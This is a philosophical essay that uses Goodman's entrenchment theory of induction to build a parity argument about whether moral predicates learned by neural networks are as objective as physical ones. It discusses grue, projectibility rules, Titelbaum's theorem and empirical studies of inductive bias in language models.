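# From Goodman's entrenchment theory of induction to the objectivity of learned moral concepts: an argument from parity

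## The riddle of induction, moral objectivity and the argument that joins them

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) held that people should generalise with the word "green" rather than with certain strange rivals to it, because "green" has long been used this way and the rivals have not. He offered no deeper reason. "Green" is a predicate, which in logic means an expression that applies to some things and not to others. "Conducts electricity" and "cruel" are predicates too. If Goodman is right about predicates in general, then the predicates of physics are fit for prediction because of human habit. This matters for ethics because a common complaint against moral concepts is that they come from us and not from the world.

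The comparison extends to artificial neural networks. A network trained on examples learns predicates for sorting its inputs, some physical (round, metallic, moving) and some moral (cruel, unfair, dishonest). The parity claim is that the physical predicates are no more mind-independent than the moral ones. Someone who accepts this claim and trusts the network's physical predicates has less reason to dismiss its moral ones as human artefacts. Even if the parity claim is true, it is a separate question whether it supports the objectivity of morality or undermines that of physics.

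### Grue and bleen

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that logic never guarantees such an inference, and he explained our predictions as a habit of expecting what has regularly happened. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman called this explanation roughly right but too loose, because only some regularities create expectations. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a lecture room is a third son doesn't make it more credible that the other men there are. Yet "all copper conducts electricity" and "all men in this room are third sons" have the same logical form. A predicate or hypothesis is projectible if observed cases can support it for unobserved cases, and the puzzle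 is what makes a predicate or hypothesis projectible.

Goodman's famous example shows how bad the puzzle is. Choose a moment *t* in the future. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. For things that are either green or blue, the two pairs of words cross over like this:

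| | Green things | Blue things |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examined before *t* | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before *t* | bleen | grue |

The definitions group emeralds that people look at before *t* with, say, sapphires that nobody looks at until later, and nothing changes colour at *t*.

Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. Since *t* has not arrived, each of those emeralds falls in the top left cell, so each is also grue. The same observations therefore fit both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. These hypotheses conflict, because an emerald first examined after *t* is grue only if it is blue. Goodman extends the problem beyond emeralds by defining an "emerose" as an emerald examined before *t* or a rose examined later. All emeroses examined so far are grue, which "confirms" that roses examined after *t* will be blue.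 With a suitable predicate, the same observations support any prediction.

Most people first object that "grue" is illegitimate because its definition mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not. Rudolf Carnap, the logical empiricist, developed this objection carefully in 1947, proposing that only "purely qualitative" predicates, which do not refer to particular times and places, are fit for induction. Goodman answered that whether a definition mentions a date depends on which predicates one starts with. The left-hand column of the table defines "green" in the other vocabulary: a thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The right-hand column does the same for "blue". For a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" is the one that mentions a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson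 Goodman* sets the four definitions side by side and concludes that no criterion of syntax or meaning could separate the projectible predicates from the rest.

That conclusion is narrower than it may look. Goodman accepted that "green" supports induction and "grue" does not, but he denied that the form of their definitions explains the difference. The symmetry between the definitions also leaves open the possibility that green things share something physical that grue things lack, as realists will argue.

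For Goodman, "green" beats "grue" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have actually made more past inductions with it or with predicates true of the same things. "Grue" fits all the past data but sorts future cases in a way that nobody would project. One may object that a record of use explains why we *do* project "green" but not why we *should*. Goodman had already offered an answer. He argued that we justify an inference by showing that it follows an accepted rule, and justify a rule by showing that it yields inferences we accept, adjusting each to the other as we go. The agreement between them is "the only justification needed for either". The political philosopher John Rawls later named this procedure reflective equilibrium. Anyone who wants more from induction than this kind of agreement will find entrenchment unsatisfying and will probably reject the parity argument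 at its first step.

### Moral facts and Mackie's charge

In ordinary philosophical use, a matter is objective if it does not depend on anyone's point of view. Dasgupta (2025) starts from this idea in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates it with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever we think, so if we all believed otherwise, we would all be wrong. But it is worth $1,000 only because of what people think, and if everyone thought it was worth more, it would be. The dispute about morality is largely about whether wrongness is more like the diamond's composition or its price.

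The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) says that moral realists need only believe that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. It notes that some accounts also require independence from human thought and practice. The parity argument concerns this stronger version, on which some moral claims, like claims about carbon, are true independently of anyone's attitudes or practices.

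Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgments are claims about what is true, but they think none of these claims are true. Their view is usually compared to an atheist's view of religion, on which believers make real assertions about God but nothing exists that would make those assertions true.

Constructivism lies between the two. According to the encyclopedia's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hold that no normative truth is fixed by facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. What agents *would* agree to can differ from what they now believe, so a constructivist can say that a whole society is mistaken about slavery. Goodman's account of induction lends itself to a similar view of science, on which correct standards of inquiry are products of a practice or procedure of reasoning.

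The parity argument tries to answer a charge made by J. L. Mackie, whose *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens its first chapter with "There are no objective values." His best-known support for this claim is the argument from queerness. On the standard reading, which Berker (2019) lays out in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, any moral obligations would have to be objectively prescriptive, meaning they would by their own nature motivate people or give them reasons to act. Nothing in the world is like that, the argument goes, so there are no moral obligations. *The Argument from Queerness* divides the case into several sub-arguments, each meant to show that some supposedly essential feature of objective values has no place in a scientific picture of the world.

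Berker thinks the standard reading gets Mackie's conclusion wrong. By his count, Mackie denies the existence of objective values forty-six times in the chapter and never says that there are no moral values. On Berker's reading, Mackie held that moral values exist but depend on our desires, choices and concerns, so that people make morality rather than discover it. The textual evidence for this reading is good, and the reading suits the present purpose because it leaves objectivity in dispute. A reply to Mackie then has to show that wrongness is at least as objective as things whose objectivity he accepted, but it does not have to prove that cruelty is wrong.

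A companions-in-guilt argument tries to defend the objectivity of morality by showing that an objection to it would also discredit something we accept. Lillehammer, in *Companions in Guilt Strategy*, gives the general pattern. Some feature seems to discredit one set of claims, but a less controversial set has the same feature. If the feature does not discredit the less controversial claims, it does not discredit the others either. Terence Cuneo's 2007 version uses facts about reasons for belief as morality's companion. The parity argument uses the predicates of physical science, and the shared feature is dependence on human practice.

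Such an argument can answer only part of Mackie's charge. He objected that values depend on us, and also that objective values would in themselves have to require people to act in certain ways. Showing that "green" depends on practice exactly as much as "wrong" does would not answer the second objection, because something's being green does not require anyone to do anything.

### What it is for a network to learn a predicate

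A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, until the last layer produces an output. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match many examples. During training, the intermediate numbers may form a pattern that is strong for one sort of input and weak for another. If later layers use that pattern, so that changing it changes the output, then the network sorts its inputs by the pattern, and the pattern is a learned predicate. There does not have to be a word for the pattern, and the network does not have to understand or approve of anything.

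Goodman's riddle also applies to training a network. Many different sortings agree on all the training examples but disagree on new cases, just as they did with the emeralds examined before *t*. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, "cow" and "large animal on grass" fit the examples equally well and differ only on new cases, such as a cow on a beach. If every message that the trainers labelled as cruel contains an insult, "cruel" and "insulting" also fit equally well, but they differ on a polite but cruel letter. Something besides the examples must help settle which sorting the network ends up with.

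### The argument in six steps

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Only entrenchment makes a predicate projectible.
2. Entrenchment is a fact about practice: about which inductions people have actually made.
3. Entrenchment, or something in training that does the same work, selects the physical predicates that networks learn.
4. It selects the moral predicates that networks learn in the same way.
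5. Therefore the learned physical predicates and the learned moral predicates are equally mind-dependent.
6. Therefore either both are objective or neither is.

The six-step list is a reconstruction, since no single text contains all the steps. Steps 1 and 2 are Goodman's. He was writing about human language, so steps 3 and 4 extend his view to a subject he did not discuss. Step 5 states the parity claim, and step 6 follows Lillehammer's pattern. The idea that grue-like rivals threaten objectivity also appears in recent metaphysics. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, treats a challenge of this kind from Dasgupta as a threat to the objectivity of facts stated in ordinary concepts, and argues that a proper understanding of objectivity removes the threat. Their dispute does not depend on Goodman's theory of entrenchment or concern neural networks.

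The steps can fail separately, and the damage differs from case to case.

Suppose the causal structure of the world makes "green" projectible, and its record of use is only a sign of this. Then Step 1 is false, and physical predicates are subject to a standard outside practice. Moral predicates might be too, but this would have to be shown without help from the appeal to entrenchment.

Step 2 is close to true by definition, but a reader could misread it as saying that entrenchment is only a fact about practice. People tend to drop generalisations that fail, so which inductions they kept making depends partly on how the emeralds and the copper behaved. Entrenchment therefore depends partly on the world, perhaps more so for "conducts electricity" than for "unfair".

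Steps 3 and 4 are partly empirical. An untrained network has no history of predictions, and its design or training method may favour some sortings for reasons largely unrelated to anyone's past inductions. If this is true of physical predicates, the argument may still hold for human concepts but establishes nothing about learned ones. Step 4 could also fail on its own. A network might learn "round" from regularities in images and "cruel" from the labels people attach to messages, in which case its moral predicates would depend more on people's labelling than its physical predicates would. Or moral words might not be used for projection at all. To call an act cruel is to condemn it, and it is not obvious that this predicts anything. Entrenchment would then neither support moral predicates nor count against them.

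Step 5 can fail even if the first four hold, because "mind-dependent" has more than one meaning. Dasgupta distinguishes whether a judgment's truth depends on a point of view from whether its choice of concepts does. Practice may explain why we sort stones by "green" and not by "grue", but it does not make the stones green. A speaker of the grue language who understood our word would agree that they are green. Mackie's doubt about values went beyond the choice of moral vocabulary. So physics and morality might be on a par in how their concepts are chosen and still differ in what makes their judgments true.

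The last step needs a premise missing from the list, that nothing except this mind-dependence bears on whether the predicates are objective. Mackie's point about demands is a reason to doubt that premise, because moral predicates could fail to be objective for reasons unrelated to induction. Even with the premise, "both or neither" can be read in two ways. On the rescue reading, physical predicates are objective, so moral ones are too. On the deflationary reading, moral predicates lack mind-independence, so physical ones also lack it. Lillehammer warns that a similarity of this kind can support either conclusion, and the six steps give no reason to prefer the one a defender of morality would want.

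## How past use decides which predicates may be projected

Step 1 of the argument is that entrenchment alone makes a predicate projectible. Goodman developed this idea into rules for sorting hypotheses. In these rules, past use serves only to choose between hypotheses that the evidence supports equally. Most of the dispute about Step 1 concerns whether anything else could settle that choice.

### Goodman's rules

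The rules apply to general hypotheses such as "All emeralds are green". At any moment, some emeralds have turned out to be green (positive cases), some may have turned out not to be (negative cases), and the rest are undetermined. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman (1983) calls a hypothesis supported if it has positive cases, violated if it has negative cases, and exhausted if it has no undetermined cases left. A false hypothesis remains unviolated until someone finds a counterexample.

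Only hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted stay in the running. Many of these conflict, as the green and grue hypotheses do, and here entrenchment comes in. As Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, states the rule, a hypothesis overrides a conflicting one if its subject term or its predicate term is much better entrenched than the rival's, and the other term is at least as well entrenched. Goodman then sorts hypotheses into three classes:

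- A hypothesis is *projectible* if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and every such hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden.
- It is *unprojectible* if it is unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden.
- It is *nonprojectible* if it and some conflicting hypothesis are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and neither is overridden.

This table shows how the rules treat four hypotheses at a moment before *t*, using invented numbers. The last two numerical columns show how often people have projected each term or any other term true of the same things.

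| Hypothesis | Positive cases | Negative cases | Undetermined cases | Record of subject term | Record of predicate term | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All emeralds are green | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 400 | 12,000 | projectible |
| All emeralds are grue | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 400 | 3 | unprojectible: overridden |
| All emeralds are blue | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 9,000 | unprojectible: violated |
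| All emeralds in this tray are green | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12,000 | unprojectible: exhausted |

"Blue" has an excellent record, but that can't help a hypothesis the evidence has already refuted. The tray hypothesis is true but has nothing left to predict. Only the green and grue hypotheses need a comparison of records. Since both are about emeralds, we only need to compare the records of "green" and "grue", and the difference between 12,000 and 3 is so large that exact totals are unnecessary.

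A green emerald first dug up after *t* refutes the grue hypothesis without any appeal to entrenchment, and a blue one refutes the green hypothesis, whatever its record. But a tiebreaker is always needed, because one can always define another version of "grue" with a later date.

A hypothesis is nonprojectible when it conflicts with another and past use doesn't favor either one. Suppose two newly coined predicates both fit every sample of a new mineral examined so far but differ on the remaining samples. If neither predicate has been projected much before, and no better-entrenched hypothesis is available, Goodman's rules don't allow us to project either one.

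A use of a word adds to its record only when it projects a hypothesis, which means adopting the hypothesis while some of its cases are still undetermined. Philosophers have written "grue" many thousands of times, but almost never to predict the colour of anything. Goodman admitted that the line between projective and other uses is inexact, and Dorst thinks that little depends on it. But it may matter a good deal for moral words, which people often use to condemn rather than to predict.

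### Classes, words and inherited entrenchment

Strictly speaking, the class a predicate picks out becomes entrenched, not the word itself. Past predictions made with "grün" or "verde" therefore count towards the record of "green". If someone coined "verdant-hued" tomorrow for exactly the green things, it would immediately be as well entrenched as "green". A class with no name could also be well entrenched, provided that people have often projected it under some description.

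A rule based only on a class's own record would count against new scientific predicates. When chemists isolate a new element, nobody has yet projected anything about it. Goodman therefore allowed a predicate to inherit entrenchment from another to which it is suitably related, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The relation depends on what he called parent predicates, which apply to classes. Each is a parent of any predicate that picks out one of those classes. "Chemical element", taken as true of classes of samples, is a parent of "gallium". So when "gallium" was new, it could inherit entrenchment from the long record of predictions about elements.

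Goodman's example uses bags of marbles. Someone draws a few marbles from bag B, finds them all red, and wonders whether every marble in B is red. The predicate "marble in bag B" has almost no record of past projection. But the bag comes from a stack, and each of the other bags opened so far has contained marbles of a single colour. These bags support the *overhypothesis* that every bagful in the stack is uniform in colour. The overhypothesis doesn't specify B's colour, but anyone who accepts it can learn a lot from a few red marbles. If the other bags had held mixed colours, the same few marbles would have been weak evidence that every marble in B is red.

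The overhypothesis must itself be projectible. A grue-speaker could propose that every bagful is uniform in some gerrymandered respect, and the bags opened so far would also fit this. We then have to use entrenchment to choose between the two overhypotheses. So inheritance lets evidence about other bags bear on this one, but some predicates must still have a record of past use.

Past use therefore decides only among the hypotheses that observation has not already eliminated. Evidence about related cases can also make a new predicate acceptable to project. Goodman called the projectibility that his definitions yield "at best presumptive", since indirect evidence can raise or lower it. But for every hypothesis like the green one there are endless grue-like rivals, one for each date and each colour, and no observation made so far conflicts with any of them.

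### Does use make a category right?

Realists could accept all these rules and still think that a record of use is only a sign of what makes a predicate projectible. Goodman (1984) argues instead that entrenchment makes a category right, so its rightness "derives from rather than underlies entrenchment". He describes entrenchment as the result of "inertia modified by invention". On his account, a valid induction needs right categories as well as certain formal relations between its sentences. A category is not a sentence, so it is neither true nor false, but a wrong category makes an induction invalid even if its conclusion happens to be true.

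Goodman says that it "does not matter here" why some categories became entrenched and others did not. W. V. Quine and Richard Boyd, whose answers belong to the realist reply, think it matters a great deal. Goodman had no objection in principle to a psychological answer. In a passage that Dorst quotes, he says that one would make our initial choices of predicates less a matter of chance and would not conflict with his theory. But he doubted that anyone would find one. A mental mechanism that steers people towards "green" would have to respond to some feature that projectible predicates share, and if there were such a feature, we could define projectibility by it directly. *Goodman and the Project of a Constructional Definition of “Valid Induction”* argues that psychological discoveries could not replace entrenchment in any case, because Goodman wanted a definition that preserves our inductive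 practice as far as possible.

The 1984 essay states this order of explanation but does little to establish it. Goodman observes that entrenchment, however it came about, "provides the required distinction" between right and wrong categories. But a symptom can also provide a distinction without explaining it. A doctor may pick out measles patients by their rash, though the rash doesn't cause measles. To show that entrenchment is more than a symptom, Goodman needs a reason to think that nothing more basic makes a category right. His most direct attempt to give one came in an exchange more than twenty years earlier.

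### The reply to Barker and Achinstein

In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein tried to defend the idea that "grue" is defective because it refers to a time. A painter can represent the colour of all green things with one pigment. They argued that even a painter who grew up speaking the grue language would need two pigments for grue things, green for those examined before *t* and blue for the rest.

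Goodman answered that this depends on what counts as a representation. A painter could adopt black and white cross-hatching as the sign for grue, and then a single picture would be enough. If Barker and Achinstein reject cross-hatching because people do not normally depict colours that way, their test relies on custom. The pictures are then unnecessary, since one could simply say that "green" is a customary predicate and "grue" is not. According to Goodman, they had appealed to entrenchment "in a more roundabout and covert way".

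Dorst thinks that this reply contains Goodman's real argument for entrenchment, and he shows how to generalise it. For any proposed test for projectible predicates, we can find a nonstandard reading of its wording on which "grue" passes. The proposer then has to insist on the standard reading, and Goodman can answer that the test excludes "grue" only because of custom. Dorst applies this to a test that Frank Jackson proposed in 1975. Jackson pointed out that an emerald we have examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it before *t*, but it would not have been grue. Philosophers usually evaluate such "would have" claims by asking what happens in the possible situations most similar to the actual one. A grue-speaker with a different standard of similarity could say that the emerald would have stayed grue and not green. So Jackson's test, too, seems to rely on our customary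 notion of similarity.

Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, thinks this symmetry is only apparent. If the grue-speaker means what we mean by "would have been", he claims that the colour of emeralds depends on when people look at them, and our general theory of light and matter gives us reason to reject this. If he has changed the meaning of "similar", he no longer disagrees with us about what would have happened. Warren adds that anyone who predicted with the altered notion of similarity would expect blue emeralds after *t* and find green ones. But nobody has seen that result before *t*, so it is awkward to use it against someone who doubts our predictions.

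His more general point is better. When philosophers offer a constraint to rule out a strange interpretation, reinterpreting the *sentence* that states it doesn't answer them. They were proposing that things must be a certain way, and rereading their words doesn't change how things are. "Copper conducts electricity" is true only if its words have their customary meanings, but that doesn't make it a claim about custom. The same may be true of a test of projectibility. Goodman's reply works against Barker and Achinstein because their test needed a rule about which pictures to allow, and custom was the only apparent candidate. But a test isn't about custom just because we state it in customary words. Dorst himself worries that the generalised argument would show that any two objects share all their features.

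### Why evidence alone cannot choose

A theorem by Michael Titelbaum supports Goodman more firmly, but on a narrower point. In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum (2010) asks what it would take for a body of evidence to favour one hypothesis over another objectively, in a way that does not vary from person to person. He writes *f*(*h*₁, *h*₂, *e*) for "evidence *e* favours hypothesis *h*₁ over hypothesis *h*₂", and considers two conditions on this relation.

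One condition is that favouring is *substantive*, meaning that in at least some cases evidence *e* favours hypothesis *h*₁ over hypothesis *h*₂ even though the three are logically independent. Nearly everyone accepts this, since our evidence surely favours the hypothesis that the sun will rise tomorrow over the hypothesis that a giant Cadillac will rise instead, though it entails neither.

The other condition is that favouring *treats predicate permutations identically*. If swapping some predicates for one another turns *h*₁ into *h*₂ and *h*₂ into *h*₁, and leaves the content of *e* the same, then *e* favours neither hypothesis over the other. A relation that broke this condition would treat some properties as special before any evidence came in.

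For example, let *e* be the evidence that every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Let *h*₁ be the hypothesis that a certain emerald, first examined after *t*, is green, and *h*₂ the hypothesis that it is grue. Swapping "green" and "grue" exchanges the two hypotheses and leaves the evidence unchanged. If favouring satisfies the permutation condition, *e* gives us no reason to prefer *h*₁ to *h*₂.

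Titelbaum proves that no favouring relation can satisfy both conditions. For any two hypotheses and any evidence with no special logical relations between them, he shows how to construct a language that expresses the same three propositions and in which swapping predicates exchanges the hypotheses but preserves the evidence. Under the permutation condition, the evidence then favours neither hypothesis. Since this holds for every such trio, favouring is never substantive. The proof requires only a finite number of basic sentences, so it doesn't depend on oddities of infinite sets.

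He also explains the result with a picture of possible worlds. Evidence about emeralds rules out all the worlds in which the examined ones were not green. Some of the remaining worlds contain green emeralds after *t* and others contain blue ones. If we think the green worlds are more likely, we must have ranked them higher before we had the evidence, because the evidence only removed worlds.

Claiming that some properties are simply special doesn't solve the problem. The metaphysician David Lewis held that some properties are "natural", meaning that they mark real divisions in the world, and Titelbaum allows that he may have been right. But if it is an empirical question which properties are natural, we can answer it only if we already know what the evidence favours. Adjusting a list of special properties and a set of judgments about evidence until they agree also fails. Either people who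 start with different lists and judgments end with different ones, or the procedure itself favours some properties from the beginning.

The theorem therefore shows that something must privilege "green" in advance, but it doesn't show what. It could be entrenchment, an inborn tendency, or an a priori insight into which properties are special, if people have such insight. The world's own divisions might also determine what our evidence favours, although we can never tell in a particular case that they do. Titelbaum prefers to conclude that what a body of evidence favours depends partly on features of the person who has it. This suits Goodman, who would add that the relevant features are habits of prediction, most of them shared.

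Titelbaum warns against using entrenchment as a guide to natural properties. In the late eighteenth century Lavoisier introduced "oxygen" as part of a theory meant to replace that of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. The fact that "phlogiston" was the older word would not have helped a chemist decide which word marked a real division in nature. This is a weaker objection to Goodman's own rules, because observations can violate a phlogiston hypothesis, and then its record no longer counts. For example, metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if burning releases something. But where the evidence supported both theories equally, and "oxygen" had no well-entrenched parent predicate from which to inherit entrenchment, Goodman's rules would have favoured "phlogiston". He can attribute the eventual change to "invention", but he has no account of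 what makes one invention better than another beyond its surviving the evidence and coming into common use.

### Description and justification

Dorst distinguishes two tasks in assessing the complaint that Goodman describes our choices of predicate without justifying them. The first is to *demarcate* the acceptable inductions by finding an informative rule that picks them out, and the second is to *justify* them by explaining why we should trust a prediction that fits the rule. Most philosophers want the justification, but Goodman thought there could be none beyond an accurate demarcation.

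Goodman's project has some content because he requires an informative account of good induction. Saying that good inductions are those with projectible predicates would be useless, since "projectible" just means fit for good inductions. But we can investigate a predicate's record of use without first deciding which inductions are good.

Dorst constructs a rival rule that raises the question of whether to keep using Goodman's rules after *t*. Call a hypothesis "protoprojectible" if it is projectible and the time is before *t*, or if it is unprojectible and the time is after *t*. Every success so far of the rule "well-entrenched hypotheses are projectible" has also been a success of the rule "well-entrenched hypotheses are protoprojectible". We could prefer Goodman's rule because "projectible" is the better-entrenched word, but that would use the rule to support itself. Dorst doesn't consider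 this a crippling problem, and it shouldn't be one for Goodman, who never promised a defence of induction from outside our practice.

If Goodman has only described which predicates people project, a realist can accept the whole description and add that people project "green" because of what green things are like. The parity argument claims that physical predicates get their standing from practice, and this claim needs the stronger thesis of the 1984 essay, that use is what makes a category right.

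Other critics looked for hypotheses that the rules put in the wrong class. In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965), Howard Kahane argued that the theory fails as a solution to the riddle. Andrzej Zabludowski then attacked the theory in a series of papers between 1974 and 1982, and Goodman and Joseph Ullian answered him repeatedly. Dorst calls the attacks ingenious and the rebuttals equally brilliant. In *A Query on Entrenchment* (1978), Creath also credited Goodman's side with an ingenious defence, though he saw one obstacle that had not been widely discussed.

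Neither side clearly won. Even a successful counterexample would not necessarily refute the theory, since Goodman expected to revise his rules when they conflicted with inferences we accept, and in 1970 he published an improved version with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler. The parity argument can survive some faults in the rules because it relies on the more general claim that practice, and no deeper fact, determines which predicates may be projected.

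### Which class did past speakers pick out?

Dorst's own objection is to that general claim. To compare the records of "green" and "grue", one has to know which classes people picked out in the past. People often called limes, grass and emeralds "green", but everything they examined and called green before *t* was also grue. Their usage fits both the hypothesis that "green" stood for the green things and the hypothesis that it stood for the grue things, so the riddle about emeralds also arises for what past speakers meant.

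Goodman seems to have ruled out the obvious explanations of how we learn "green" rather than "grue". Parents teach "green" by pointing to samples, but each sample is both green and grue. They could add that the word applies to anything of the same colour as the samples, but a grue-speaker would understand "same colour" differently. Ullian, replying to Barker and Achinstein, suggested calling the grue-speaker's notion "sameness of schmolor". Goodman also objected to the claim that human beings are built to generalise from samples in the same way, on the grounds that an inborn tendency would need some feature of the green things to respond to.

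Dorst argues that appealing to each person's own past use would make Goodman's problem worse. The appeal might seem to help because I presumably know which class I had in mind, even if I am unsure which one my neighbours had in mind. But if nothing except entrenchment distinguishes "green" from "grue", it is unclear what could have made it true that I was using one and not the other, because two predicates can't have different histories of use unless they already differ in some other way.

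This makes Goodman's riddle similar to the one in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The answer should then have been 5. Every earlier sum the person did fits both functions. If he says he was following a rule, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, the sceptic gives "count" a strange reading too. The sceptic concludes that there was never any fact about what the person meant. Dorst argues that the riddle of induction, as Goodman understood it, is a special case of this problem.

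Goodman might answer that every inquiry takes some things as clear and that facts about our own language are among them. Dorst finds this arbitrary, because the same arguments make facts about the emeralds and facts about the speakers look equally unclear. Warren's point about constraints suggests a better reply. What a speaker means by "plus" depends on what he does when he adds, and the sceptic can't change what he does by reinterpreting the word "add". Similarly, if people would refuse to call a blue emerald "green" after *t*, this is a fact about them, whatever words we use to report it. The reply needs defending, because Kripke argued against explaining meaning by what people are disposed to do, but it correctly locates the difference between "green" and "grue" in how speakers are disposed to use the words.

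Given such facts, there is a definite record of which predicates people have projected, and Goodman's rules work as before. A community of grue-speakers would have different dispositions and would project "grue", so facts about what people mean don't by themselves make "green" the right choice. But if people can respond to green things as a group, something besides entrenchment distinguishes that group from the grue things, and Goodman can no longer argue that entrenchment has no possible competitor. His rules may still sort hypotheses correctly, but losing that argument removes the main support for the word "only" in Step 1.

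Without such facts, the parity argument faces a more serious problem. Kripke's sceptic can question whether past speakers meant *cruel* by "cruel" as easily as he can question whether they meant *green* by "green". Physical and moral predicates would then be on a par only because neither kind would pick out a definite class, and we would have no judgments whose objectivity we could compare.

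## What selects the predicates that neural networks learn

Steps 3 and 4 of the argument are that either entrenchment or something in training with the same function selects the physical and moral predicates that networks learn. Experiments on networks bear on both claims.

### Why the training data cannot choose

Take the earlier case in which every cruel message in the training set also contains an insult. A very small network could score each message on two features. Feature *a* is 1 if the writer means to hurt the reader and 0 otherwise, and feature *b* is 1 if the message contains an insult and 0 otherwise. The network computes a score

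*s* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* − 2

and turns it into a probability that the message is cruel, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Training adjusts the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ to reduce the loss, which measures the network's error. A common measure is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label.

Suppose half the training messages have both features and the label "cruel", and the other half have neither feature and the label "not cruel". Since *a* equals *b* in every message, the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. Here are three networks whose weights add up to 4:

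| Weight on intent to hurt | Weight on insult | Training loss | Probability of "cruel" for a polite but cruel letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.50 |

More messages of the same two kinds would never separate these networks, although they disagree sharply about the polite letter.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to show how general the problem is. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone who has tasted six kinds has two left to predict, and there are four ways of labelling those two as tasty or not. Whatever method the taster uses, it gets both kinds right in one of the four cases, both wrong in another, and one right in the remaining two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion, drawn by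 some theorists, that all learning methods are equally good, because it treats every labelling as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They conclude only that a method that learns from data alone must have an *inductive bias*, a leaning towards some generalisations over others that does not come from the data.

A network's bias toward certain predicates can come from people, through labels and text, or from how often a pattern occurs in training. It can also come from the network's design and training method, in which case it need not reflect anyone's past use of a predicate.

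### Human labels and human text

Human entrenchment influences a network most directly through training labels. If the trainers add polite but cruel letters to the training set and label them "cruel", a network that relies entirely on insults to identify cruelty will have a high loss on them. The trainers have then ruled out a rival predicate by applying the word as people already apply it. They can't rule out every rival this way, because some other gerrymandered predicate will always fit the enlarged set too.

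Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, apply Goodman's riddle to hiring. They imagine a company that discriminated against women for twenty years and trains a system on résumés from that period. The simplest pattern in these data is that women perform worse, and the system projects it. They also describe police forces that use arrest records to decide where to patrol. More patrols in a district lead to more arrests there, which seem to confirm the original prediction. Projecting the hypothesis therefore helps to produce its positive cases, whereas predicting that emeralds are green does not make them green. Social predicates can thus owe more to past projection than "green" does.

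Language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, take in human habits on a much larger scale. Their training text contains many predictions that people made with "green" and very few made with "grue". Some evidence suggests that these models generalise as people do. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) gave several language models a task that psychologists had used to study how people learn rules built from logical concepts. Across four experiments, the language models matched people's behaviour at least as well as the best earlier models, which treated learning as Bayesian inference over a "language of thought". This result is consistent with networks learning human habits of projection from text, but the match could also come from a similar bias that has another source.

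Direct tests of grue-like predicates in language models seem to be scarce, but *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) reports a similar experiment. Someone who sees the numbers 93, 43, 83 and 53 may suppose that the rule is "odd" or "ends in 3". Both rules fit, but only "odd" allows 97. The study compared people and a Bayesian model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which sometimes had information about the candidate rules. Earlier work had reported that language models do poorly in such cases when given only the task instructions.

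We have a good reason to favour "ends in 3" that doesn't depend on entrenchment. If someone picked four odd numbers at random, the chance that all four would end in 3 would be only 1 in 625. A proper grue test would need two rules that this kind of reasoning can't separate, one familiar and one gerrymandered.

### How often a pattern occurs

A pattern that occurs often in the training text also has more influence on a language model's weights. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this would affect performance even on tasks where probability should not matter. In one test, a model had to decode a message by shifting every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common in Internet text than a shift of 12, though neither is harder. GPT-4 decoded a sentence correctly when the shift was 13, but when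 the shift was 12 it produced a fluent, unrelated sentence about the apocalypse. Its accuracy at translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game, was 42% for the most common version of the rules and 23% for a rare one.

The effect became smaller in later systems but did not disappear at once. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues tested o1, a model that OpenAI trained specifically to reason. It often did as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones. But on the cipher task, its accuracy still ranged from 47% when the correct answer was an improbable string of words to 92% when it was a probable one. Much stronger models have since replaced both GPT-4 and o1, so these figures illustrate a tendency of next-word training and don't measure the limits of current systems.

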